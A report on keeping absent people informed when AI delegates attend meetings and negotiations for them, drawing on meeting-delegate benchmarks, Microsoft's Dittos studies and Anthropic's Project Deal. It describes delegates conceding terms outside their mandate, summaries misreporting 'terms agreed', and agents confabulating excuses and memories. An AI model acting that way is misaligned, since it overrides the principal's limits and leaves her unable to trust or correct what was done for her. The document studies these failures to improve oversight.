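# Keeping an absent principal informed after delegating live interactions to AI

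## What a person stops seeing when an AI attends in their place

An AI delegate takes part in a meeting, call or negotiation for an absent person, called the principal, a term from the law of agency. Before the event, the principal gives the delegate a mandate, which sets out the goals, the facts the delegate may share and the commitments it may make. Afterwards, the principal reads an account of what happened and decides what to do next. The principal knows only what is in that account and what other participants choose to tell them.

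People have always sent colleagues to meetings and heard about them second-hand, but software can stand in for them far more often than any colleague could. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the journalist Sarah Kessler describes a chatbot copy of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky that holds about 100 conversations a day. Someone who built a chatbot to save time is unlikely to read 100 transcripts every evening. AI note-taking does less but has spread much further. 9to5Google's *Google Meet adding in-person ‘Take Notes for me’ and Drive ‘projects’* (2026) quotes Google's figure of more than 110 million attendees in a single month.

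In a hypothetical case, a purchasing manager has two meetings at the same time and sends an AI delegate to one of them, a 45-minute video call with a supplier. The mandate she gives the delegate covers price and delivery dates but does not mention liability. At minute 31, the supplier objects to a clause in the draft contract that would make it pay for losses from late deliveries. The delegate says "we can probably live with that", and the conversation moves on. That evening, the manager opens the summary, which reads "terms agreed".

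It is unclear what the delegate conceded. The supplier may have understood that the clause was gone. The words could also mean that the buyer would accept a softer version of it, and "probably" leaves room for the buyer to accept no change at all. The manager sees none of this ambiguity, and her summary may even be half right, since the two sides could well have settled price and delivery.

### Why a live event differs from a task done alone

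A live interaction is a meeting, call or negotiation in which other people respond at once and waiting for the principal causes problems. Much of what people hand to AI systems lacks both features. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes personal assistants that notice when a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price by $300, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The shop is unlikely to notice if the user approves an hour or two later. At minute 31 of the supplier call, however, the person on the other side of the screen would infer something from a long silence.

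The reply also starts to have effects before anyone can review it. At minute 32, the supplier might concede on price because what it heard at minute 31 led it to believe it had won on liability. By the time the manager reads her summary, the supplier might have told its lawyers. Whether the delegate's words legally bind her company is a separate question, and the supplier will plan around them without waiting for the answer.

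No one can rerun the meeting, either. A programmer who doubts an AI system's claim that its code works can run the code, and can restore an earlier version if it fails. The manager can ask for a second call, but the supplier will now know that the buyer wavered on liability. So she can check the AI's account of the first call only against whatever record the software kept and the memories of people who may have an interest in remembering it their way.

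### What the principal has to know

To oversee a delegate, a principal needs at least five pieces of information:

1. What the participants decided, and what they left open.
2. What the delegate promised in the principal's name.
3. Who objected, and to what.
4. What the delegate left unsaid.
5. How sure the account is of each of these.

"Terms agreed" gives the manager a doubtful answer to the first question and nothing on the rest. The objection would matter to her even if the delegate had conceded nothing, because it shows where the supplier expects trouble. She would also want to know whether someone said "agreed" aloud or the summarizing software inferred agreement because everyone changed the subject.

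What the delegate left unsaid is the awkward item on the list, because no record of the words can contain it. The delegate never told the supplier that liability lay outside its instructions, and a flawless transcript would show only the six words it did say. To find the gap, the manager has to compare the transcript with her mandate and notice that the mandate gave the delegate nothing to say about liability. She is well placed to do this because she wrote the mandate, but only if something prompts her to look.

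### Three arrangements, and the products of 2026

How much of the list matters depends on what the AI system is allowed to do in the call. Some systems only take notes, others could, in principle, draft a remark and speak it once the principal approves, and a few speak on their own. An AI that only takes notes can't promise anything, so it reports what other people said and did, but one that speaks for the principal also has to report what it said and did itself.

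Most of the widely sold products are note-takers designed mainly for people who do attend. Google Meet's "Take notes for me" transcribes the call, writes a summary with action items, saves the notes to a document and emails a recap, according to Google (2026). MeetGeek, which sells a rival note-taker, describes OpenAI's Meetings plugin for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT Meeting Notes* as a beta for Pro and Business users of the new Mac app. The plugin captures the call through the computer's microphone and system audio, without adding a visible participant, and gives the user a private page with a personalized summary and suggested action items. Since it listens through the user's machine, at least that machine has to be in the call. Pandey (2026), in *ChatGPT for Mac takes on Granola with meeting notes*, adds that the plugin helps with follow-up work.

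Anthropic's Claude Meetings, which launched in beta on Google Meet in November 2026, does more than take notes but doesn't stand in for anyone. Reuters' *Anthropic Brings Claude To Google Meet To Tackle Tasks Live* (2026) reports that the company wants to move AI from recording meetings to doing the work that follows from them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026), Claude joins as a visible participant and posts a notice in the chat. People on the call can ask it questions aloud or in writing. By default it answers in writing, and it can draft documents and whiteboards while they talk. Claude addresses its answers to the group and does not present them as the position of an absent colleague.

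The default settings would also keep Claude out of the supplier call. Claude does not join when the invitation includes someone from outside the organization, and it leaves if an outsider joins partway through. An administrator can lift that restriction, and Claude then transcribes the guests but does not reply in the chat. *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Team customers can invite Claude from the start, while on Enterprise plans an administrator has to enable the feature first.

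None of these meeting products requires an absent principal to approve each remark. The closest feature in Claude Meetings is a request for permission before Claude looks something up in a person's connected tools, such as last year's budget for an event. This protects the person's data but doesn't settle who speaks for them. Approving each remark would also require the manager to be reachable at minute 31, in the middle of her other meeting, while the supplier waited.

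Some systems can speak on their own. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run themselves, has a *Google Meet plugin*. In the plugin's default mode, the agent receives a live transcript, composes an answer and speaks it into the call in a synthetic voice. A user who wants only a record can choose a separate transcribe mode, so one setting determines whether the software acts as a note-taker or a delegate.

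Executives' AI doubles are the better-known case, but they vary widely. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, lets more than 1,000 employees talk to a chatbot that he trained on his interviews, public writing and internal communications, The Straits Times reports. The chief marketing officer of the storage company Wasabi used a video of his avatar to "present" at a board meeting he could not attend. Unlike Rachitsky's chatbot, the video could not take questions, so it was not a delegate in the sense used here. When Kessler phoned Rachitsky's chatbot about a made-up peanut brittle company and said that her customers were children, it told her that she was really selling to their parents. The advice may be good, but the chatbot gave it in Rachitsky's name and in something close to his voice.

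The doubles in Kessler's report mostly give advice or rehearse conversations, and she mentions none that bargained over a contract. Some people refused doubles even for these uses. When Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double, they wanted to meet him instead. The supplier meeting therefore goes beyond the common uses of 2026, but only slightly, because software that can listen and answer aloud in a video call is already available.

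### The chain from the event to the principal

Information about the supplier call reaches the manager in stages. It starts with what the delegate and the other participants say and do. Live updates may give her some of it during the call. Software transcribes the speech, and a summary or self-report then draws on the transcript or the delegate's own memory of events. The manager reviews what she has received, then makes a decision. Information can be lost at every stage, and later stages seldom restore it.

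Some people withhold information when a machine is listening, so it never reaches the record. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, told the Associated Press that he will not discuss anything substantive until an AI notetaker is off (ABC News, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, 2026). If a lawyer like Daniels had been on the call for the supplier, the liability objection at minute 31 might have come by telephone the next day instead. The manager would then have had an accurate record of the meeting with no mention of liability.

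When a live update arrives late, the absent person may lose the chance to act on it. A message at minute 31 would let the manager tell the delegate to keep the clause open, but at minute 46 the same message could only inform her. Live help may also leave little record. Google Meet's Ask Gemini assistant can tell latecomers what they missed if note-taking is on, but Google (2025) states that the assistant stores no caption data after the meeting and that using it produces no transcript.

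A transcript keeps people's words but loses much of how they said them. It also leaves out anything the software couldn't hear. Syracuse University's *Meeting Summaries with Claude* warns staff that automatic transcripts cover only the main meeting room, so they miss conversations in breakout rooms. A transcript may also not show who was speaking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, the help page for an older recording feature, explains that the software writes "Speaker 1" when it cannot identify someone by name. That feature deletes the audio after transcribing it, and Anthropic keeps a transcript, a summary and descriptions of what was on screen, but no audio. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if speech recognition misses a word such as "probably", there is no recording to recover it from.

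A summary, which is a shorter account written from the transcript, can omit something the principal needed to know or fabricate something the interaction does not support. "Terms agreed" does both because it leaves out the objection and reports an agreement on liability that nobody reached. Researchers have measured how often each type of error happens. A self-report, in which the system describes its own remarks, also raises the question of how it accounts for its own mistakes.

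Sharing settings also affect which record of a meeting the principal sees. When a ChatGPT user shares a page from the Meetings plugin, colleagues see the notes but not the transcript, according to MeetGeek. A manager who relied on a colleague's copy might read "terms agreed" and would have no transcript to check it against. With Claude Meetings, invitees from the organization can see the transcript and edit what Claude made, so the notes the manager opens may already include someone else's corrections.

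Review is the only stage that works back from the summary to the transcript, so it can recover what the summary left out, but it takes attention. Forty-five minutes of talk comes to roughly 6,000 to 7,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and the recap is short so that nobody has to read them. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications, because a fabrication is a sentence the manager can doubt and look up. Nothing in "terms agreed" would lead her to minute 31, so she would have to search the whole transcript for a problem she has no reason to suspect.

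The last stage is her decision, which is less useful the later it comes. If she finds the exchange that same evening, she can write to the supplier that liability is still open, with some embarrassment. If she finds it three weeks later, the supplier may have set its prices and arranged its insurance assuming the clause is gone. She would then know exactly what her delegate said but could do far less about it.

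## How AI delegates behave in meetings and negotiations

A delegate's behavior affects what the principal can later learn from a transcript or summary. The delegate works from its mandate, decides at each turn whether to speak, and chooses what to say. Researchers have tested the last two steps in some detail, mostly by replaying old meetings with a language model in place of one participant. They know much less about how well a delegate keeps to the limits in its mandate.

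### What goes into a mandate

*MEETING DELEGATE* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype delegate and the first benchmark for testing one. The prototype's mandate has one list of questions and topics the principal wants to raise and another of facts the delegate may share, each with the context in which it may be shared. In one test case, when the meeting turns to who has expertise in emotion detection, the delegate may mention that the principal worked on it for a bachelor's thesis.

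The contexts matter most in a negotiation. The purchasing manager might let her delegate tell the supplier that she can wait two more weeks for delivery, but only if the supplier offers a lower price in return. If the delegate mentions the two weeks before the supplier makes that offer, it gives away something she meant to trade, even though the statement is true and the fact was approved.

When Hu and colleagues removed the contexts from 121 test cases and left only the facts, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed. This suggests that a model can find a relevant fact without a hint, which would help principals who can't foresee every turn of a conversation. The scores measured whether the model spoke and made the expected points, but they didn't count facts shared at the wrong moment, and the researchers left privacy for later work. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model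 would hold a fact back when it should.

A mandate also has to specify how much the delegate may decide. Hu and colleagues propose introducing delegates in three phases. In the first, the delegate shares only what the principal has explicitly approved and makes no decisions. In the second, it can propose decisions but needs the principal's approval, so it must reach the principal during the call. In the third, it decides alone, guided by the principal's goals and preferences. Their prototype belongs to the first phase, where saying "we can probably live with that" would break the rules however the supplier understood it. In the third phase, the same words might be allowed, and the manager would have to judge whether they served her goals.

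### When to speak and when to stay silent

Hu and colleagues built their benchmark from 61 English transcripts of real project meetings, cutting each one off at various points. They gave a model the mandate and everything said up to the cut, then compared its response with what the real person went on to say. In 846 "matched" cases, the real person had spoken next. Someone had addressed the person by name in 30.9% of these cases, the conversation had implied it was the person's turn in 54.5%, and the person had spoken unprompted in 14.7%.

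A delegate that talked constantly would do well on those cases, so the researchers also made 294 "mismatched" cases by replacing the principal with someone who had no part in the exchange. In these, the right response was to say nothing.

| Model | Spoke when the real person had spoken | Stayed silent when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4 | 68.9% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.8% | 81.7% |
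| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 96.2% | 37.0% |

No model did well at both speaking when it should and staying quiet when it shouldn't. Llama3-70B took almost every chance to speak, but it also spoke in 63% of the cases where it should have kept quiet. Gemini 1.5 Pro intruded far less but missed about four in ten chances to speak. Which error is worse depends on the meeting, since a needless remark wastes only a few seconds in a weekly status update but could cost money in the supplier call.

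GPT-4o's response rate depended heavily on the kind of cue. It responded in 94.3% of cases where someone used the principal's name, 71.9% where the cue was implicit, and 61.3% where the principal had chimed in without being asked. Delegates were therefore least reliable when nobody had asked for the principal's view, which is often when an objection is most useful. Some failures had little to do with understanding. Sometimes the model correctly recognized that someone was addressing it but said nothing, and at other times it stayed quiet to avoid interrupting an ongoing conversation.

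A delegate can miss even a direct question if the transcription software gets the principal's name wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this on 122 cases by replacing the principal's name with a similar-sounding word, such as "Jason" for "Jisen". GPT-4o's response rate fell to 68.0%, and GPT-4's fell from 86.7% to 53.3%. If the supplier asks the manager by name whether she accepts a price and the delegate says nothing, the supplier may take the silence for reluctance.

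When the models did speak, about 60% of their responses contained at least one point that the real person had made. GPT-4o did best, with 67.3%. Multiplying that figure by its response rate, to account for the times it stayed silent, means it got a principal's point across roughly 52% of the time. About 44% of GPT-4o's points matched the real person's, and another 42% came from the mandate but were not what the person had said at that moment. Some 10% repeated things already said in the meeting, and just under 4% were fabricated. For the manager, the 42% is more worrying than the fabrications, because it includes facts she would have kept to herself at that point, such as her two spare weeks.

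Current models would very likely score higher than the old ones tested in the benchmark, where the version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024. But the delegates were also helped by unrealistically good mandates. GPT-4 wrote these from what each participant said in the same meeting that the delegate then had to attend, which a real principal couldn't know in advance.

### Giving the delegate a running picture of the meeting

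Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, reimplemented the earlier design with GPT-4o and tried it on a different set of meetings. It stayed silent through 51.4% of the absent person's chances to speak. They blame the way such a delegate reads the meeting. At every turn it gets the raw transcript and has to work out afresh what the group has decided, who holds which view and whose turn it is. Their own system, called CAPA (Collaborative Agent Predictive Architecture), keeps track of these things as the meeting goes on:

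1. Before the part of the meeting it will attend, a language model writes a profile of the principal, with their role, expertise and way of speaking, and a briefing with points the principal might make.
2. As people talk, a module called the Perceiver updates the "meeting state". This records the current topic, decisions, open questions, each participant's stance, the points someone has already covered, and who has the floor.
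3. A Predictor forecasts what will come next. The modules that choose the delegate's action do not see this forecast.
4. A Controller decides whether to speak. It ranks the points in the briefing by relevance, checks whether they are still worth making, and weighs whether the principal is the right person to speak now. If it decides to speak, it commits to one specific claim or question.
5. A Generator puts that claim or question into words, in the principal's style.
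6. After the next few remarks, one judge (also a language model) compares the forecast with what happened, and another rates the delegate's action. A wrong forecast suggests that CAPA misread the meeting, while a poor action after a correct forecast suggests that it understood the meeting and chose badly. A Recalibrator then corrects the meeting state and gives guidance for the next decision.

Separating the choice of a point from its phrasing would also help a principal. When the manager's delegate said "We can probably live with that" at minute 31, it could have meant "open to discussing a cap on liability" or "accept the clause change". If the delegate had stored its point before putting it into words, the manager could tell whether it had phrased a defensible idea badly, as in the first case, or made a bad decision, as in the second.

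In one of the replayed meetings, a group designing a remote control wondered whether there were LEDs beneath the buttons. The absent person was the group's user interface specialist, and the briefing included a point about where to put LEDs. The older kind of delegate stayed silent because nobody had addressed the specialist. CAPA detected an open question, a suitable speaker and a point no one had made yet, so it suggested putting the LEDs around the buttons or inside them. In the recording, the real specialist made the same suggestion in their next remark.

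Khan and colleagues scored CAPA on 137 recorded meetings from the AMI corpus, in which four people play a team designing a remote control. They used the first 60% of each meeting to prepare the delegate and the last 40% to test it. The test covered 1,126 "idea units", each a single claim, proposal or relevant fact that the real participant contributed. For each one, the delegate received the conversation up to a cue and had five turns to make the same point. It earned credit only if the point matched and was neither fabricated nor redundant. Language models judged the responses, and their verdicts agreed substantially with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

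| What the delegate did | Older design | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent throughout | 51.4% | 2.5% |

Fabrication was rare, at 1.5% for the older design and 0.6% for CAPA. The running notes seem to explain most of CAPA's improvement. When Khan and colleagues replaced the notes and the recalibration with 50 turns of raw transcript on a sample of 20 meetings, credited points fell from 50.5% to 28.1%. Removing only the recalibration lowered credited points by about four percentage points.

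CAPA almost never stayed silent, but nearly half the time it spoke without making the point that the real person made. In some of these cases, it raised a point that the briefing supported but the real person didn't raise at that moment, and a principal might be happy with that. In others, it made the right point but left out an important qualifier. In the supplier call, that small error could turn "we can accept the clause if you cap our losses" into "we can accept the clause", and the manager might well have preferred silence.

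The test has other limits. The main results come from GPT-4o, which was old by September 2026, and the delegate's behaviour depends on the model. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, CAPA stayed silent in 17.8% of episodes. Every episode also centres on something the real person actually said, so the 2.5% figure is weak evidence about whether CAPA would stay silent during a discussion that did not concern its principal.

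More importantly, the people in a recording can't react to CAPA's proposals. A real supplier would answer, perhaps with a question that the briefing doesn't cover, and the delegate would have to deal with that answer quickly. CAPA took 21 seconds on average to decide and respond, of which about 10 came from a pause built into the test software. The remaining delay of about 11 seconds is still a long time to leave someone waiting on a call, though a faster model would shorten it.

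### Missed chances leave no trace

Suppose the manager's mandate requires the delegate to ask whether the supplier can deliver in March. At minute 12 the supplier starts talking about its factory schedule, and the delegate says nothing. The transcript will show a conversation about factory schedules, but not that the delegate missed its best opening to ask. A summary that accurately reports what was said could therefore still leave the manager unaware of the missed opening.

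Khan and colleagues, as engineers, ran into the same difficulty. When a delegate speaks when it shouldn't, they can use what it said to work out which module failed, but a delegate that stays silent leaves them nothing to examine. The manager is worse off. Khan and colleagues knew what the absent person would have said because that person was present when the meeting was recorded, but there is no recording of the supplier call with the manager in it.

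She can still check the transcript against her mandate, marking each item as raised by the delegate, covered by someone else, or never raised. Software could do much of this, since CAPA's meeting state already tracks which points the group has covered. If nobody raised an item, she could search the transcript for talk of delivery dates to see whether there had been a chance to bring it up.

The delegate's own log might help. In the LED case, the older delegate gave a reason for staying quiet: "no explicit or implicit cue for the User Interface participant". A principal who saw that next to the question about LEDs would spot the mistake at once. But a delegate has to decide at every turn whether to speak, so a complete log of its silences could be as long as the meeting. The log would be manageable only if the software picked out the silences that related to something in the mandate.

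Checking against the mandate can't reveal points the principal never thought to include, such as liability. The manager can still discover what happened at minute 31 because the delegate spoke. If it had kept quiet while the supplier rewrote the clause, she would find no unauthorized promise and no unticked item on her list. She would have to notice the new clause herself and realize she would have objected to it.

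### How other people treat a delegate

What people say in a meeting depends partly on whom they think they are talking to. In *Dittos*, Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied stand-ins that look and sound like a particular person and have information about them. They held focus groups with 24 people, then staged meetings with ten groups, totalling 39 employees of a large technology company. In these "Wizard of Oz" meetings, a human operator played the part of the AI. Each team met both a Ditto, which resembled their absent colleague, and an agent that did not. The Dittos showed promise for making the colleague seem present, earning trust and informing decisions. The study also raised concerns about etiquette, professional reputation and who would be accountable for what a Ditto said.

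*Dittos* (Cutrell, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft Research position paper by some of the same researchers, draws on three years of building and studying these systems. They write that people may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant even when the same AI produces the words of both, and that Dittos "manufacture" trust through identity. In their lab, Dittos also confidently said things the real person never would, made up memories and derailed meetings. If the supplier hears a concession in something like the manager's own voice, it may give the words more weight than the software's reliability justifies, and she will find it harder to explain afterwards that they weren't hers.

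A small experiment with working software shows that an AI stand-in can create obligations for the person it represents without anyone intending it. *IRL Dittos* (Lee, Junuzovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a life-sized AI copy of an intern, projected onto the wall of an office hallway for two hours a day over four days. The copy ran on GPT-4o, spoke in a clone of the intern's voice, and talked to 21 people. It interrupted some of them because it mistook a pause for the end of a sentence, and it told someone about an office birthday party that did not exist. One of the intern's friends made plans with the copy to meet the intern at a café. Unless the system or the friend told the intern about the plan, the intern would not know to go.

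Another participant, who knew the intern only from work meetings, did not know whether to blame the intern or the software for the delegate's rudeness. Others said their opinion of the intern had not changed. A principal whose delegate interrupts a supplier can't be sure how the supplier will react, and people seldom volunteer that they found someone rude.

People may react differently to an AI clone of their boss. In six workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed short stories about AI clones of managers. One manager thought a clone would carry more authority than an assistant, because it is "your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". A worker expected to leave the clone talking in the background, "like a Zoom meeting with camera and mic off". Staff might therefore treat the clone's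 words as official but only half listen to them, which would be awkward for an absent manager. Participants also hoped workers would tell a clone things they didn't dare say to the boss directly, unlike the lawyer who won't discuss anything substantive in front of an AI notetaker. These reactions were imagined, so the workshops can't show how participants would behave.

### When agents bargain for people who are away

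Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the largest test of AI agents bargaining over real goods for absent people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each spent less than ten minutes telling the AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Claude agents then traded for them in Slack, the workplace messaging service, with a budget of $100 each. The employees could not step in, and the agents did not consult them before closing a deal. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

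Anthropic ran three more versions of the market to find out what happens when some people have a weaker agent. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

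People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four versions without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. With so few people, that split could also be chance, but some of them may have sensed a difference.

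Unlike ordinary principals, these participants saw four outcomes of the same market. The bike's owner would normally see only that it had sold for $38, which may seem reasonable for a broken bike. Likewise, the purchasing manager could read a perfect transcript of the supplier call, find nothing to object to, and never learn that a better negotiator would have got another 5% off.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a standard from game theory to judge how well agents bargain for firms in a supply chain. The standard is a "perfect Bayesian equilibrium", in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers come in. By this standard, an agent can fail its principal by giving value to the other side, as Haiku did with the bike, or by destroying value through delay or by accepting a deal that is worse than none. A firm that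 uses the same agent with hundreds of suppliers would repeat any systematic error hundreds of times. The approach works when researchers set the payoffs, but a real manager doesn't know the supplier's costs and would struggle to calculate the equilibrium for her own call.

The participants in Project Deal also had less influence over the bargaining than they might have thought. Some asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one, but Anthropic found no significant effect of these instructions on how often items sold or for how much, after allowing for the higher asking prices that the tough sellers had set. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its principal had requested. A principal who sees the requested style in a transcript could easily conclude that the instruction had also affected the deal. Anthropic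 notes that other researchers have found that prompting does affect how agents perform, so the question remains open.

Some of the agents' conduct would have been hard to anticipate when writing any mandate. One bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, blamed a slow reply on a busy move to a new home. Anthropic describes the details as confabulated. A principal can easily check a price afterwards, but a list of completed deals would probably not include a made-up excuse about their private life, and they might first hear of it when a colleague asked about the move.

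People seem reluctant to hand over this much control when they have a choice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. 44% preferred an advisor, which suggested offers and left the decision to them, and only 19% preferred a delegate, which bargained for them. Yet the group's total gain rose significantly only when people had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than the players' own in every version of the game, but people with an advisor often changed or ignored its suggestions. This complicates the case for having the manager approve each remark, since her changes could make the deal worse. But the study's main result is about the whole group's gains, and a delegate can increase the total while getting its own principal a smaller share.

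## Updates and questions while the meeting is still running

The delegate can talk to the supplier without the purchasing manager approving every remark, and it can message her during the call so that she doesn't have to wait until the evening for news. She is in another meeting, but her phone is in front of her, and she can still change what the delegate says until the supplier hangs up.

Some of these messages are updates, which give her information and need no reply, such as "The supplier can deliver in March". Others are escalations, in which the delegate asks her to decide something during the call, such as "The supplier wants to drop the clause on late deliveries. Do you accept?" When she gets an update, she has to spot any problem herself and step in. An escalation identifies the problem for her, but the delegate can escalate only a problem it has noticed.

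### Following one meeting from inside another

The manager has to decide how often she wants to hear from the delegate and how she will reply. Frequent updates would keep her better informed about the call but interrupt her own meeting more often. If the delegate sends a few possible answers with a question, she can tap one in a second, but she can only choose from answers the delegate thought of. If she wants to say "only if they cap it at 10% of the order", she has to type it, probably while someone in her own meeting is talking to her.

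A continuous feed would let the principal catch problems the delegate missed, but it takes a lot of attention. In *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf* (Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara, 2025), 18 pairs of people held five-minute voice calls about fictional students. One person in each pair was responsible for asking questions while doing two-digit sums, with a bonus for solving enough of them. In one version, that person asked the questions without a delegate. In another, a delegate asked them using clips of the person's own voice, and the person could neither hear the call nor step in. In a third, the person could listen to the delegate's call, read a live transcript and take over by speaking, and the screen changed color when the delegate had no suitable reply.

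People solved the most sums when a delegate handled the call and they couldn't follow it at all. They solved 36% fewer when they could follow the call and step in, which was no better than having no delegate (33% fewer). This was partly because they still did about 60% of the talking on their side. Eleven of the 18 also said they felt compelled to watch the conversation closely, and nine felt this even when the delegate was responding well. However, nine people disliked being unable to take part when they were cut off from the call, and one described it as being "in the dark".

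The calls were short and the delegate was primitive, so a better one might need less watching. Still, the manager sent a delegate because she was needed elsewhere, and following a live feed could take up most of the attention she had freed. A delegate that worked without her listening and messaged her only when it got stuck might save more of her attention, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

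Watching several delegates would be harder still. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 11 people kept track of multiple AI coding agents at once. Five of them put two to four sessions side by side on one screen and caught most changes of status, but the windows were so small that they easily missed details. Across the group, people often missed an update when they turned away even briefly. The paper recommends a single place to check on every agent and step in. By the time a principal looks back at a live meeting, the supplier will have moved on to the next item, whereas a coding agent's output will still be there.

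Updates therefore have to make sense to someone who has missed the last ten minutes. *Since U Been Gone* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for virtual-reality meetings that shows returning participants a summary of what each speaker said while they were away. People who used it rejoined the conversation faster and remembered more than people who had only live captions attached to the speakers' avatars. Those participants had been in the meeting before they dropped out, but the manager may be reading about the supplier call for the first time, in which case an update such as "they've moved on clause 14" would mean little to her.

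### Escalating at minute 31

When the supplier objects to the liability clause, the delegate must first recognize that its mandate doesn't cover the point. Software like CAPA could compare its running notes on the meeting with the mandate and find no entry for liability. Otherwise, the delegate might wrongly treat a broad goal, such as closing a deal on price and delivery, as permission to settle any other point that blocks it.

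Many gaps in a delegate's information don't show until the work is under way, so it can't ask every question before the call. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, then gave AI agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Likewise, the manager's delegate might not think to ask about liability from reading its mandate alone.

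Next, the delegate has to keep the conversation going without conceding anything. It can give a holding reply such as "I don't have instructions on liability, so I'll confirm with her and come back to it before we finish." If it said "That should be fine, I'll just confirm with her", the supplier would expect a yes, and the manager would have to take back an apparent concession if she refused. Whether such a provisional yes binds her is a legal question, but it would weaken her position either way.

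A holding reply also puts the supplier at a disadvantage, because the supplier has revealed its objection without learning anything about the buyer's position. If it was about to offer a lower price, it now has to decide whether to do so before knowing who bears the losses from a late delivery. It may also suspect a tactic, since negotiators have long used an absent boss as an excuse for not conceding. If the delegate says "I'll confirm with her" five times in 45 minutes, the supplier could reasonably ask why it is negotiating with the delegate.

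The nearest evidence on how people react to such replies is fairly encouraging. In Cheng and colleagues' calls, only three of the 18 people on the other end suspected automation. Several found innocent explanations for the delegate's odd remarks, such as assuming they had been unclear when it repeated a question. But they didn't know that a machine might be speaking, and nobody was waiting for a decision because the calls were only for exchanging information. A supplier who knows they are dealing with software may be less patient.

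While the supplier talks, the delegate has to frame the question for a principal who will read it in a few seconds and knows nothing about the last half hour. A useful message might read: "Supplier won't accept liability for losses from late deliveries. Your instructions don't cover this. Insist, offer a cap, or leave it open? I'll leave it open unless you reply by 10:36." If the delegate wrote "Supplier wants a small change to clause 14, OK?", she would probably approve it. An escalation is a very short summary, and what it omits can mislead her, as it can in the recap that evening.

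The principal's answer loses value while the delegate waits for it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by withholding part of an agent's instructions and supplying it at different points in the work. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never got the missing information. The chance rose to 0.78 if the information came a tenth of the way through, but only to 0.50 at three tenths, and by seven tenths the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use kept its value longer, until roughly the halfway point.

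Those agents were working alone on computer tasks and could redo some of their work. The manager's delegate can discuss delivery dates while it waits, but it should avoid settling the price, because the supplier will charge more if it has to accept the liability. If the delegate agrees to a price at minute 34 and the manager answers at minute 36, the delegate may have to renegotiate both the price and the liability.

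The manager may not answer at all, so the mandate should say what happens then. Leaving the point open is usually the safest default, as long as the delegate tells the supplier so and reports it to her afterwards. If the delegate instead wrote "I'll accept unless I hear from you", her silence would become a concession. But leaving a point open can cost her money, for instance if the supplier offers a discount that expires when the call ends. Only she can say in advance how much such an offer is worth to her.

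### When a question is worth the interruption

If the delegate escalated everything, the principal would be no better off than if she had attended. The usual rule is to ask when p × L > C, where p is the probability of a wrong choice, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the loss from interrupting her and waiting for a reply.

Suppose that wrongly giving up the clause would cost the manager's company $40,000, and that there is a 20% chance she would refuse to give it up. The expected loss from conceding without asking is 0.2 × $40,000, or $8,000. If asking costs $500, counting the disruption to her own meeting and the strain of keeping the supplier waiting, the delegate should ask. If the question were instead whether a pallet should arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday, with the same 20% chance of a wrong answer that would cost $300, the expected loss would be $60 and the delegate should pick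 a day without asking.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) state the same rule as a confidence threshold. An agent should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − C/L, which in the supplier call is 1 − 500/40,000, or 98.75%. They prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when the agent's confidence is accurate, and that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the cost.

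The rule is most likely to fail because that condition isn't met. If the delegate puts the chance of a refusal at 1% when it is really 20%, it calculates an expected loss of $400. That is less than the $500 cost of asking, so it tells the supplier "we can probably live with that". The true expected loss is $8,000, so the delegate has followed the rule correctly but made a choice that is $7,500 worse on average than asking.

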